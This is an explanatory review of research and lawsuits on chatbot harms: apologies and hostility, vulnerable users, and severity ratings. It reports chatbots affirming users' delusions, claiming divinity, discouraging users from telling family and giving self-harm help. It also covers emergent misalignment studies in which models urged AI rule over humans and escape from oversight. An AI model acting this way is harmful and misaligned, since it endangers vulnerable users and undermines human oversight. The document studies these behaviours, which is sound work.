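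*From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) found that in logs of students' conversations with ChatGPT, apologies were the strongest positive predictor of continued engagement. Wrong answers and statements about ChatGPT's limits predicted less engagement. But chatbots often apologize after a complaint, and the students who complain may be those who would have continued anyway.

### Apologies and user hostility

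A much larger log study seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (September 2026), Zeng, Hasan and He analyzed 777,453 English conversations from 2023, many of them from a website where people compare LLMs. They detected user hostility both with a list of word patterns for things like insults, threats and coercion and with OpenAI's automatic labels for harassment and hate. They then looked at 721,020 cases in which a user replied to a chatbot's message.

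The word list flagged 3.16% of the replies that followed an apology as hostile, compared with 1.66% of the others. After adjustment for factors such as refusals and message length, the odds of a hostile reply were 1.56 times as high after an apology using the word list, and 2.19 times as high using the automatic labels. When Zeng and colleagues also adjusted for whether the user had already been hostile, these ratios fell to 1.25 and 1.64.

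In a check using an LLM judge, only about 40% of the word list's flags were correct. False alarms don't seem to explain the result, though, because the association was stronger in categories where the flags were more accurate.

Chatbots tend to apologize when something has gone wrong, which is also when people get angry. This alone could produce a similar gap, so no one can tell from the logs whether apologies cause hostility, and Zeng and colleagues do not claim that they do. In an invented example, users are hostile in 4% of their replies when a conversation is failing and in 1% when it is going well, whether or not the chatbot has just apologized. Because the chatbot apologizes much more often in failing conversations, hostile replies are still more common after apologies.

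| Conversation | Replies after an apology | Hostile | Other replies | Hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failing | 6,000 | 240 (4%) | 14,000 | 560 (4%) |
| Going well | 1,600 | 16 (1%) | 78,400 | 784 (1%) |
| Total | 7,600 | 256 (3.4%) | 92,400 | 1,344 (1.5%) |

In this example, hostility is more than twice as common after an apology, even though apologies have no effect on it. Accounting for earlier hostility only partly removes this misleading association, because users can grow frustrated over several polite messages before they swear. They may also be reacting to not getting what they asked for. In a small sample of genuine apologies from the logs, 57% only deflected the user's request.

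Comparing 24 LLMs with each other gives the opposite result: those that apologized more often received less hostility after their replies, with a correlation of −0.47. Zeng and colleagues suggest that better-trained LLMs apologize more, frustrate people less and attract calmer users. Less frustration is the likelier reason, because how often an LLM apologized was unrelated to hostility in users' opening messages, which offers little support for the claim about calmer users.

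Researchers could test whether apologies cause hostility by randomly adding them to otherwise identical replies. But the apologies in such a test would follow errors and refusals, as most of those in the logs do, so the test would not show how people respond when a chatbot apologizes for an insult.

### What users do after an offense

Some users may stop using a chatbot that has offended them. Ashktorab and colleagues asked people how strongly they agreed that they would be angry about each mistake and would not use the chatbot again. The combined ratings averaged between 3.3 and 3.7 out of 7, slightly below the midpoint, but people don't always do what they predict. Others may use the chatbot less without quitting. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) found that people became less willing to give a robot tasks after as few as two errors. In UMSI's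 *Robot*, a University of Michigan news release, Lionel Robert worries that people may work around a robot they distrust, so it may get no chance to show that it has improved. Similarly, a user whom a chatbot has insulted might still ask it for recipes but never again for comments on a job application.

Users can easily retaliate against a chatbot because they face almost no consequences. In Fogg and Nass's experiment in the 1990s, people worked less carefully for a computer that had been unhelpful. In the logs that Zeng and colleagues studied, the share of user messages flagged for hostile language, such as insults and threats, rose from 0.53% at the second turn to 1.25% at the twelfth in conversations of at least twelve turns. Some of these flags were false alarms, but the rise is consistent with growing frustration. Retaliation could also prolong a dispute, since LLMs sometimes copy the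 tone of the user's messages.

Many people keep using a chatbot that frustrates them. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026) suggests that people value an LLM more because they have put effort into working around its faults, and that those who see it as human-like more easily forgive its failures as honest mistakes. The paper proposes these explanations but does not measure the effects. People may also continue because they have no good alternative, for example when their taxes are due at midnight, so continued use is weak evidence of forgiveness.

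Distrust could also spread to other chatbots. In Law and colleagues' experiment, people who readily used customer-service chatbots rated their overall trust in the unfamiliar banking chatbot at 5.13 out of 7, compared with 3.71 for those least inclined to use them. How often people had used such chatbots made no significant difference to their trust. The difference in trust between willing and reluctant users fits the idea that experience with one chatbot shapes trust in the next, but trusting people may also be readier to use chatbots. The researchers asked about earlier experience only after the test, when a breakdown could have influenced the answers.

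### Testing repair after an insult

None of these repair experiments used a chatbot that openly insulted its users. Experiments with deliberately rude machines, such as Ludlage's study of an LLM and Roth and colleagues' study of the robot Pepper, did not test apologies. Any advice on how a chatbot should make up for an insult therefore relies on research about errors, cheating and risky choices.

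A proper test would randomly assign people to different offenses and repairs, then follow them long enough to see what they do. Participants would have to agree to use a chatbot that might be rude, and the researchers should exclude anyone in a mental health crisis. The table outlines one possible design.

| Time | What happens | What researchers measure |
|---|---|---|
| Days 1 and 2 | The chatbot helps with everyday tasks. | The three kinds of trust, and how often people accept correct and wrong answers |
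| Day 3 | The chatbot gives a polite correct answer, a polite wrong answer, or a correct answer with an insult. After the error or insult, it ignores the problem, apologizes, explains or denies. | Mood and the three kinds of trust |
| Days 4 to 7 | The chatbot behaves the same way toward everyone. | Acceptance of correct and wrong answers, hostile messages, and quitting |
| One month later | People choose between this chatbot, another company's chatbot and a search engine for a new task. | Their choice, and their trust in each option |

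The groups that see the chatbot ignore the problem are essential for comparison, because some trust may return without any repair. Measuring separately how often users accept correct answers and wrong ones would show whether an apology restores well-founded trust or just makes people less careful.

The test would need many participants. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, the usual approximation is:

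people per group = 15.7 ÷ d²

Detecting a difference of 0.6, like the one for Drew's self-correction, takes about 44 people per group, while detecting a difference of 0.2 takes about 390. Testing whether apologies work less well after insults than after errors would require four groups, one with an apology and one without for each offense. Each group would have to be twice as large because the test compares two differences. Detecting a gap of 0.2 between the two effects would therefore take about 3,100 people, roughly 12 times as many as in either banking experiment.

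## Which users face greater risk

The harm a chatbot's statement does can depend more on the reader than on the wording. Telling a man that his friends will manage fine without him would reassure him if he felt guilty about going on a two-week hiking trip, but if he were thinking about suicide, it would affirm one of the most dangerous things he believes. Most experiments on rude or boastful machines have recruited students, employees or members of online panels, and any trial of insults and apologies would have to exclude people in a mental health crisis.

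| Group | Why the same words could do more harm | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People who are suicidal | A reply can confirm that they are a burden or discourage them from telling anyone. | Lawsuits, tests with invented messages |
| People prone to psychosis or mania | Agreement strengthens a delusion, and a claim to be divine adds authority. | Case reports, health records, chat logs |
| Minors | They have less experience with relationships and with AI. | One experiment, surveys, lawsuits |
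| People sensitive to rejection | They may take a curt or careless reply as proof that nobody wants them. | Hardly any on chatbots |
| Isolated users attached to a companion chatbot | Few other people can contradict the chatbot or make up for its cruelty. | Correlations, posts by users |

The groups overlap, and a person can move from one to another. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that risk usually builds over days or weeks, with warning signs such as lost sleep and withdrawal from other people, so a single message from a harmful conversation may look harmless.

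### People who are suicidal

People who are suicidal often believe that nobody can help them and that others would be better off without them. An insult can reinforce these beliefs, and Gemini's message calling its reader "a burden on society" would have been especially dangerous to a suicidal reader. A gentle reply can also reinforce them, and it can make the chatbot seem like the only one who understands, which gives the person less reason to talk to anyone else.

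The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, blame a gentle chatbot. According to Fortune (2025), their suit against OpenAI alleges that ChatGPT gave him instructions, helped him write a suicide note and advised him not to tell his parents about an earlier attempt. In its answer, OpenAI denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Both descriptions of the chats could be accurate, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline many times and still give dangerous replies in between.

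Researchers have firmer evidence about what chatbots write than about how it affects suicidal readers. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) examined 119 articles. Some were vignette studies, in which researchers send a chatbot invented messages written as if by people in distress. These studies found that LLMs often fell short of clinical standards, but no one in distress read the replies.

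### People prone to psychosis or mania

*Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a user's existing vulnerability and pattern of use interact with the chatbot's sycophancy and invented facts. Mania could make this combination worse. People in a manic episode tend to feel unusually important and sleep very little, so they are ready to believe a chatbot's praise and may read it at night, when nobody else is awake to consult.

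Michael Lines, a 34-year-old Californian with bipolar disorder, sued OpenAI in the summer of 2026. According to Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), he first used ChatGPT for tasks such as meal plans and weightlifting advice, and later told it about his diagnosis and medication. In February 2025, the crew of a flight he was on diverted to Denver after he had a manic episode. When he described this to GPT-4o, it allegedly called the flight "a sign, a summons."

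In March, Lines wrote that he believed he was the "son of man," a biblical name for Jesus, but worried that he was "just in a crazy delusion." GPT-4o allegedly replied that doubt was "part of the journey." That reply might comfort someone nervous about a new career, but it presented Lines's doubt, a good reason to see a doctor, as a sign that he really was Jesus. The complaint alleges that the chatbot also suggested institutions might be reacting to "something divine within you" and later addressed him as Jesus and as God. When Lines objected that this was "GPT manipulation," it allegedly claimed to have seen him carve a word into something.

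The chatbot also promised Lines that Jesus would soon appear to him in person, according to the complaint. When this did not happen, Lines became angry and desperate. Later that month, he asked the chatbot to make his friends and family not miss him, and it allegedly assured him that they would carry on unaffected. He attempted suicide and spent almost two weeks in the hospital. Afterwards, the chatbot allegedly told him that he had survived "because I did not let you go."

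Brinsa's *Personalization Gave a Delusion Somewhere to Grow* reports that OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the complaint. By mid-September, the company had not answered the specific allegations. OpenAI also said its models encourage users to seek real-world help, according to Dunya News' *California man sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT worsened his mental illness* (2026).

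If accurate, the quotations are good evidence of what GPT-4o wrote, but they can't show what would have happened without it. Lines's lawyers selected them from a much longer record, and his diagnosis and the episode on the plane came before the most extreme replies. Brinsa points out that OpenAI's notoriously flattering April 2025 update can't have been responsible, because the worst exchanges took place in March. The complaint cites earlier updates and ChatGPT's memory, which carries details from one conversation into the next. Memory could have sustained the delusion, but it also stored Lines's diagnosis, which the system could have used to recognize the mania.

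Doctors' accounts tend to give chatbots a smaller role than lawsuits do. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, clinicians considered the chatbot one of several influences on the patient's behavior and engagement with treatment, but not the main cause of the psychosis. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who already believed that coded messages were guiding him on a "mission" when he entered treatment. After six weeks of medication, he had improved little and was spending most evenings alone with an AI. In both cases, the chatbot may have prolonged an existing illness.

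The largest clinical sample comes from Denmark. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a search of the health records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for terms such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT." The researchers found 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have harmed them, most often by worsening delusions, but they don't claim to have proved cause and effect. They also found patients who used chatbots in ways that may have helped, such as to understand their symptoms.

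The 38 patients are about 0.07% of the sample, but this is a poor estimate of the risk. The search found a case only if the patient mentioned the chatbot and a clinician wrote it down, so it must have missed some. The sample also includes patients who never used a chatbot, which makes the risk to users look smaller. But some of the 38 might have become just as ill without a chatbot.

People without a diagnosis can also be at risk. Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a great mathematical discovery, had no history of mental illness, according to Fortune (2025). His delusion lasted about three weeks, until another chatbot, Gemini, helped him out of it.

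### Minors

A chatbot's insults could hurt adolescents more than adults, because adolescents care more about what others think of them. But most of the available evidence is about chatbots' warmth. In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) asked 284 American adolescents aged 11 to 15, and a parent of each, to read two short chats about a student whose ideas had been ignored by classmates. One chatbot was personal ("I've got your back no matter what happens"). The other was also supportive but mentioned that AI has no feelings. The table shows the adolescents' average ratings out of 5.

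| Rating | Personal chatbot | Transparent chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Likable | 4.38 | 3.77 |
| Human-like | 4.03 | 3.30 |
| Emotionally close | 3.62 | 2.83 |
| Trustworthy | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Helpful | 4.29 | 3.88 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that adolescents found the two chatbots similarly helpful, although the averages differ more for helpfulness than for trust. The personal chatbot also told the student "I care," a mild claim to have a mind, and adolescents trusted it more than the chatbot that denied having feelings.

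More adolescents preferred the personal chatbot. Those who did had worse relationships with family and friends and more stress and anxiety than the others, so the style may appeal most to adolescents who have fewer people to turn to. But the participants only read two conversations that an LLM had written for the study, so the experiment doesn't show whether such a chatbot would make them dependent or harm them.

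*Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026), a review of research on young people, calls the evidence "uneven." It cites a study that linked more daily chatbot use to greater loneliness and emotional dependence, but cautions that the result may not apply to adolescents. It also cites a meta-analysis in which conversational AI showed some promise for reducing depression and distress. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) analyzed Reddit discussions relevant to teenagers and found accounts of comfort as well as dependence and lost friendships. People who post about their chatbots are probably more involved with them than most users, so the posts don't show how common these experiences are.

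On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI in separate state courts. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Arizona alleges ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information with it and sometimes discourages them from telling parents or friends. Iowa alleges that it gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the states argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust and then abused that trust.

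OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system could be perfect. It also said that teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. Some could still use it far more. If 99 teenagers used it for 10 minutes a day and one for five hours, the average would be only about 13 minutes. The states' suits rest on consumer protection law, which is largely about whether a company misled its customers, so a victory wouldn't necessarily show that ChatGPT had caused any particular injury.

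Earlier lawsuits targeted Character.AI, a service for chatting with fictional characters. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company over the death by suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Her complaint alleged that a chatbot playing a *Game of Thrones* character had drawn him into a romantic and sexual relationship. That December, a Texas family alleged in another suit that when their 17-year-old complained about limits on screen time, a chatbot sympathized with children who kill their parents. Character.AI said it was heartbroken by Setzer's death and announced new safety measures, but argued in court that the Constitution protects chatbot output as speech. It later barred minors from open-ended chats. The company and the families agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbots had contributed to the harm.

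### Rejection and isolation

Rejection-sensitive people readily expect rejection and react strongly to it. They might take a chatbot's curt reply or refusal as another sign that nobody wants them around, while most users would not be bothered by it. This is plausible because even computer-controlled players in the game Cyberball can make people feel excluded. *Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life* also cites research in which failures of human-like products, such as password errors, could make people feel rejected. But neither finding shows that chatbots affect rejection-sensitive people more than others.

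The nearest evidence comes from Replika, a companion app that people use as a friend or romantic partner. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2024) analyzed 35,390 conversation excerpts that users posted on Reddit between 2017 and 2023. The study classed 13.2% of the harmful excerpts as "disregard," meaning the chatbot ignored or dismissed the user's feelings. When one user wanted to talk about their feelings, Replika replied, "Nah, I'd rather not." When another mentioned that their daughter was being bullied, Replika changed the subject to the fact that it was Monday, which made the user furious. The study did not measure how sensitive these users were to rejection.

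For an isolated user, a chatbot may be the main source of comfort and advice. A cruel reply could then hurt as much as one from a close friend, and an affectionate one could make it easier to avoid people. Austin Gordon, whose death by suicide led to a lawsuit against OpenAI, turned to ChatGPT after a breakup. 404 Media quotes ChatGPT as promising him, "You can keep talking to me, no matter what you do." In the same reply, ChatGPT sensibly agreed that trying to get back together was a bad idea for now, so a rater looking for bad advice might well have approved of it. But the open-ended promise could encourage a lonely person to rely on the chatbot instead of other people.

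Diel and colleagues found 36 articles on AI dependence, more than on any other topic in their review. Problematic use tends to go together with mental health symptoms, but this could be because chatbots make people lonelier, because lonely people use chatbots more, or both.

### Hostile and agreeable chatbots

In the best-documented cases of severe harm, the chatbot was usually warm toward the user. The table lists what happened to each person, but the chatbot did not necessarily cause it. Most of the descriptions rely on allegations in lawsuits.

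| User | Chatbot's manner toward the user | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Vidhay Reddy | Hostile | Fear for more than a day |
| Adam Raine | Confiding | Death by suicide |
| Sewell Setzer III | Romantic | Death by suicide |
| Austin Gordon | Affectionate | Death by suicide |
| Michael Lines | Affectionate, claimed to be God | Suicide attempt |
| Allan Brooks | Admiring | Three weeks of delusion |
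| Stein-Erik Soelberg | Admiring, claimed to be conscious | Killed his mother and himself |

Soelberg's case shows that a chatbot can be warm toward its user while portraying other people as threats. Fortune (2025) reports that, according to a lawsuit, ChatGPT told him that he had "awakened" it, that people were targeting him because of his divine powers, and that his mother was monitoring him. The publicly available chats contain no specific discussion of killing her. A rating of how politely the chatbot treated Soelberg would have missed its claims about other people, which were the most dangerous part of these messages.

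Warm chatbots may dominate the seven prominent cases partly because people keep talking to them and can be influenced for weeks or months, while an insult often ends the conversation. But these cases are not a representative sample. Lawyers and journalists choose stories with long, striking transcripts, and a user who closed the app after an insult and felt worse for weeks would leave much less to report. Nobody can calculate from these cases how dangerous a hostile message is compared with an agreeable one.

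Hostility is much more common in the Replika posts. Harassment and violence made up 34.3% of the excerpts classed as harmful, although this category includes unwanted sexual advances and violent role-play as well as threats. The share of all excerpts that contain harmful behavior is uncertain. Human coders found it in 454 of 2,000 randomly chosen excerpts (22.7%), while the figure for the full dataset, most of which GPT-4o labeled, was 29.3%. These percentages are not rates for ordinary Replika conversations, because users chose which screenshots to post and shocking exchanges are more appealing to share than kind ones.

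### How many users are at risk

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated the share of users who show signs of distress or strong attachment in a given week. The Decoder converted these shares into numbers of people, assuming about 800 million weekly users.

| Signs in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
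| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Adding the numbers together would double-count people who show more than one kind of sign. Later publications have mostly repeated these estimates, not always accurately. *The Parallel Consultation*, for example, describes the 0.15% as users who expressed suicidal ideation, which is a broader group than the users the estimate covers, who seem to have a plan or intent.

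OpenAI cautions that rare conditions are hard to count because detecting them means accepting some false alarms. Suppose that 400 of every million users show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that finds 300 of them and wrongly flags 0.04% of everyone else would flag about 700 people. The published rate would be 0.07%, although the true rate was 0.04%, and more than half of the flagged users would be false alarms. A detector that missed more people could instead make the rate too low.

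Even perfect detection would not measure harm caused by the chatbot. Among 800 million people, many will be psychotic or suicidal in any given week whether or not they use ChatGPT. Its replies may have made things worse for some of them, helped others, and made no difference to many. To estimate the harm, researchers would need to know what would have happened to the same people without the chatbot, or at least what happened to similar people who didn't use one.

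OpenAI also reported that an update to GPT-5 had reduced unsatisfactory replies in difficult mental health conversations by an estimated 65%. It did not say how common such replies had been, so the share that remained is unknown. In a separate test of deliberately difficult conversations, the updated model gave acceptable replies 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the previous version. Both results measure the model's replies, and OpenAI did not report whether users fared any better.

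### Studying people at risk

Trials of mental health chatbots typically involve clinical supervision and purpose-built safeguards, as Diel and colleagues note, whereas most reports of severe harm involve people using general-purpose chatbots alone. If a trial also excludes everyone with psychosis or suicidal thoughts, its results provide almost no evidence about whether chatbots are safe for those people, who may be the most at risk.

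Including everyone would not be enough if the trial were small. When none of *n* participants comes to harm, the true rate could still be fairly high:

highest plausible rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a trial of 1,000 people finds no cases of serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% (the upper limit at 95% confidence), which would be 2.4 million people among 800 million users. A short trial would also miss harm that takes weeks to develop.

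Deliberately exposing vulnerable people to insults or false claims of divinity would be unethical. The simplest alternative is to document cases as they occur. In Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard recommends that clinicians start by publishing case reports with their patients' consent. These would be more informative if patients also shared their chat logs, because doctors could then compare the dates of particular chatbot replies with those of the first symptoms, missed medication and lost sleep.

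Case reports can't provide rates, so researchers also need to follow large groups of people over time. For example, they could ask patients with bipolar disorder about their chatbot use every week and check whether heavy use tends to start before or after a manic episode begins. Comparing each patient's heavy weeks with their lighter weeks would account for stable differences between people, such as how severe their illness generally is. It would not rule out a sudden stress that led to both heavier use and the episode.

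A randomized trial can be ethical if it tests extra protection rather than extra harm. All participants could receive their usual care and use a current chatbot with its normal safeguards. A random half would also get a stricter version that avoids claims about its own nature and suggests contacting a named clinician when signs of mania appear. The clinicians who described the case of substance-induced mania suggest a plan to restrict chatbot access during acute psychosis, and researchers could test that plan in a similar way. Participants would need to consent while well, and an independent committee should be able to stop the trial.

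Such a trial would need far fewer people if it recruited those most at risk. If 30% of patients would normally relapse during the trial and the protection cut this to 20%, about 290 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Among ordinary users, the trial would need about 39,000 people per group to have the same chance of detecting a drop in serious episodes from 0.3% to 0.2%.

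## How much severity ratings should count

A large chatbot service produces far more faulty replies than its developers can study one by one, so they need a quick way to decide which faults to deal with first. They could use a severity rating, a score that people or a model give for how bad an output is. However, the most damaging messages in the cases listed at the end of the last section were often the friendliest, which suggests that how bad a message looks can be very different from how much damage it does.

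Developers can use a score to estimate how much an output harms its readers, or to find out whether something has gone wrong in the model's training, instructions or filters. An output can matter a lot for one purpose and very little for the other. A death threat that turns up in a company's internal tests harms no user but may be a sign of a serious fault. A plainly worded wrong answer about a medicine dose could hurt someone badly, yet it reveals little about the model, because all LLMs make such mistakes.

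### What the numbers stand for

The best-known automatic scorer is Perspective, which Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017 to help websites moderate comments. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 61 papers that used it to evaluate LLMs and 29 that used it to filter LLM training data. Jigsaw will close the service at the end of December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, but many published results depend on Perspective's scores.

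Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that would probably make someone leave a discussion. Perspective gives a text separate scores from 0 to 1 for toxicity and for narrower attributes such as insult and threat. Its documentation, quoted in a GitHub discussion, describes these scores as probabilities, so they don't measure severity. A score of 0.8 for "You are an idiot" means that about eight in ten readers would call the comment toxic. A remark that nearly everyone finds slightly rude can therefore score higher than one that terrifies half its readers and doesn't bother the rest.

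The scores can be misleading even when read as probabilities. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw adjusted them to a collection in which half the comments were toxic, far more than in most real discussions. In such a collection, a comment that scores 0.8 has odds of 4 to 1 of being toxic. If only one comment in 20 is toxic, the starting odds are 1 to 19 instead of 1 to 1, and the same score corresponds to odds of 4 to 19, or about 17%.

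Amazon's Bedrock, a service for building applications on LLMs, has a "severity" score. According to AWS's *Score definitions*, it runs from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, and a 1 means the text closely matches the definition of whatever the safety check looks for. A mild but typical insult could therefore score higher than a cruel but unusual one.

Human raters often give only yes-or-no answers. In *Six Attributes of Unhealthy Conversations* (Price, Gifford-Moore and colleagues, 2020), 588 paid raters judged whether 44,355 comments from a Canadian newspaper's website were hostile, condescending or insulting, among other things. At least three people judged each comment, usually in under 15 seconds, without seeing the article or the comment it replied to. Each label's confidence score is the share of raters who chose it, with more weight given to those who had done well on test questions. If four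 of five raters call a comment hostile, the confidence is around 0.8 whether they found it mildly or extremely hostile.

So each of these three numbers measures either how many people would apply a label to a text or how well the label fits. None of them measures how extreme the text is, let alone how much damage it does.

### How LLM judges score misaligned answers

Many researchers now have an LLM do the rating. The method spread through research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task makes it behave badly on unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues first reported this in 2025 after further training GPT-4o on code with security flaws. The model then gave some disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, including calls for AI to rule humans. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) adds that the model told users to electrocute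 themselves and suggested violence as a way to make quick money.

In the usual method, a second LLM scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it fits human values, and also scores its coherence. On the values scale, 0 is the worst score, the reverse of most severity scales. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for values and above 50 for coherence. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) adds a third condition, that the answer must fall outside the subject of the extra training. Otherwise, a model trained on reckless financial advice would count as misaligned just for giving more of it when someone asks how to make money quickly.

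The wording of the judge's instructions could affect its scores. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, quote a common version that includes "I am worried it might be harmful for humans" and a request not to miss any harmful cases. They suspect such phrases bias the judge. A shorter version in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) defines 0 as harmful, dangerous and unethical, and 100 as helpful, safe and ethical. This scale combines several qualities in one number, though an answer can easily be safe without being helpful.

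The share of answers counted as misaligned can also depend on whether the cutoff score itself is included. When Gupta and colleagues rescored answers from a model trained on bad legal advice, 26.9% counted as misaligned if the score had to be below 30, but 42.0% did if a score of exactly 30 also counted. LLM judges tend to give round scores. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), 20 and 30 together made up more than four-fifths of all scores, so most answers were at or near the cutoff.

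One remedy is to average over all the scores the judge might have given, weighted by their probabilities:

score = sum of (each possible score × its probability)

If the judge is 60% likely to write 30 and 40% likely to write 20, the score is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 20 = 26, which is below the cutoff under either rule. With this method, Gupta and colleagues got a rate of 32.7% under both rules.

Averaging doesn't remove differences between judges, and the same score may mean different things depending on which judge gave it. When Gupta and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini as the judge, another model's misalignment rate rose from 3.7% to 8.0% for the same answers. On the 0-to-10 scale used in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), one judge gave 81% of its scores at the two ends and another gave 39% there.

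Scores are more dependable for comparing models under the same judge. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested whether one kind of training reduced misaligned answers, using five score cutoffs from 20 to 40 to decide which answers counted as misaligned. At every cutoff, at least 96% of the training runs showed a reduction. But the average reduction grew from 1.6 to 6.7 percentage points as the cutoff rose, so a developer could trust the direction of the change more than its size.

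### Agreement between raters

Researchers usually report agreement with a statistic that allows for lucky matches, such as Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two people each read 1,000 comments and flag 50 as hostile, but only 20 comments are flagged by both. They agree on 94% of the comments, mostly because there are 920 that neither of them flags. Chance would produce 90.5% agreement, so kappa is only about 0.37.

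Price and colleagues' raters agreed at about this level, as measured by Krippendorff's alpha, a similar statistic that can handle more than two raters. Agreement can be much higher for answers from misaligned models, as in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), where people and an LLM judge labelled the same 320 answers. The table gives alpha for the newspaper comments and kappa for everything else.

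| Source | What raters judged | Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price and colleagues | Insulting comments | People with each other | 0.39 |
| Price and colleagues | Hostile comments | People with each other | 0.36 |
| Price and colleagues | Condescending comments | People with each other | 0.36 |
| *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* | Misaligned answers | People with each other | 0.92 |
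| *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* | Misaligned answers | LLM judge with people | 0.87 |
| Domingues and colleagues | Eight kinds of bad behavior | Two LLM judges, each with one person | 0.59 and 0.60 |
| Domingues and colleagues | Eight kinds of bad behavior | LLM judges with each other | 0.80 |
| Domingues and colleagues | Sycophancy alone | LLM judges with each other | 0.61 |

Domingues and colleagues chose many difficult answers when they checked their judges against a person, which probably explains part of the gap between their figures and the 0.87 above. Their two judges also agreed more with each other than with the person. LLMs learn from similar text, so they may make the same mistakes. The very high correlation (about 0.95) between the scores of three LLM judges in *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) therefore does not by itself show that the scores were accurate.

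Raters agree most on extreme output. Domingues and colleagues' judges had a kappa above 0.88 for abusive content and for anti-human statements, such as the claim that AI should escape human oversight. They agreed least on sycophancy. Human raters also have trouble with condescension. Price and colleagues found that it overlapped little with Perspective's toxicity score, so a developer who relied on Perspective would probably miss most condescending statements.

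Raters can disagree without any of them being wrong. According to *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), people's experience of harassment is related to whether they find a comment toxic, and even people who agree that a comment is toxic may disagree about whether it is an insult or a threat. If one reader in 20 would find a reply devastating and the others wouldn't mind it, the average rating will be low, which is accurate for most readers but leaves out the one the developer should worry about.

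High agreement wouldn't show that the scores predict harm either, because raters can agree on how shocking a sentence is and all be wrong about how it affects people. None of these rating studies measured how the texts affected their readers. Ludlage's experiment with a rude chatbot measured people's anger but did not score the chatbot's replies. Many of those replies might have scored low on a toxicity scale because Ludlage had ruled out slurs and threats.

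Perspective defines toxic comments as likely to make people leave. The closest comparison is a 2025 field experiment on social media by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and others, which Hartmann and colleagues cite. Removing toxic posts from people's feeds reduced the time they spent there, so toxicity seems to have kept at least some people reading. Those people may still have been harmed, and posts by strangers differ from a chatbot's replies. But the result is evidence against assuming that a text's score predicts how readers will react to it.

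A direct test would be fairly simple for mild outputs. Researchers could collect a few hundred real chatbot replies with a wide range of severity scores, show each participant a random selection during ordinary tasks, and measure mood, belief and reliance the same day and a week later. They could then check how well the scores predicted the effects, and for which participants.

### Expected harm

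Expected harm is the damage an output does on average. It depends on how many people read the output, how likely it is to harm them and how bad the harm is:

expected harm = sum over user groups of (exposures × chance of harm × size of harm)

Suppose that, across 100 million conversations, a chatbot sometimes openly insults a user and sometimes makes a mildly grandiose claim, such as "I understand you better than your friends do." A different user sees each insult or claim. The figures in this example are invented.

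| | Open insult | Mild grandiose claim |
|---|---|---|
| Severity rating | 8 out of 10 | 2 out of 10 |
| Appearances | 100 | 100,000 |
| Chance of harming a reader | 5% | 0.1% |
| People harmed | 5 | 100 |

A developer who sorted faults by severity rating would fix the insult first, although the grandiose claim harms 20 times as many people. The two faults do equal damage only if each harm from the insult is 20 times as bad as each harm from the claim. A factor of 20 seems plausible if the claim typically leads someone to take one piece of poor advice and the insult typically causes weeks of distress.

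Multiplying the rating by the number of appearances overstates the claim's harm relative to the insult's. The insult scores 800 and the claim scores 200,000, which is 250 times as much, but the claim harms only 20 times as many people. The error arises because a rating scale ranks outputs without showing how far apart they are. Ratings of 8 and 2 count one insult as four times as bad as one claim, but in the example an insult is 50 times as likely to harm its reader.

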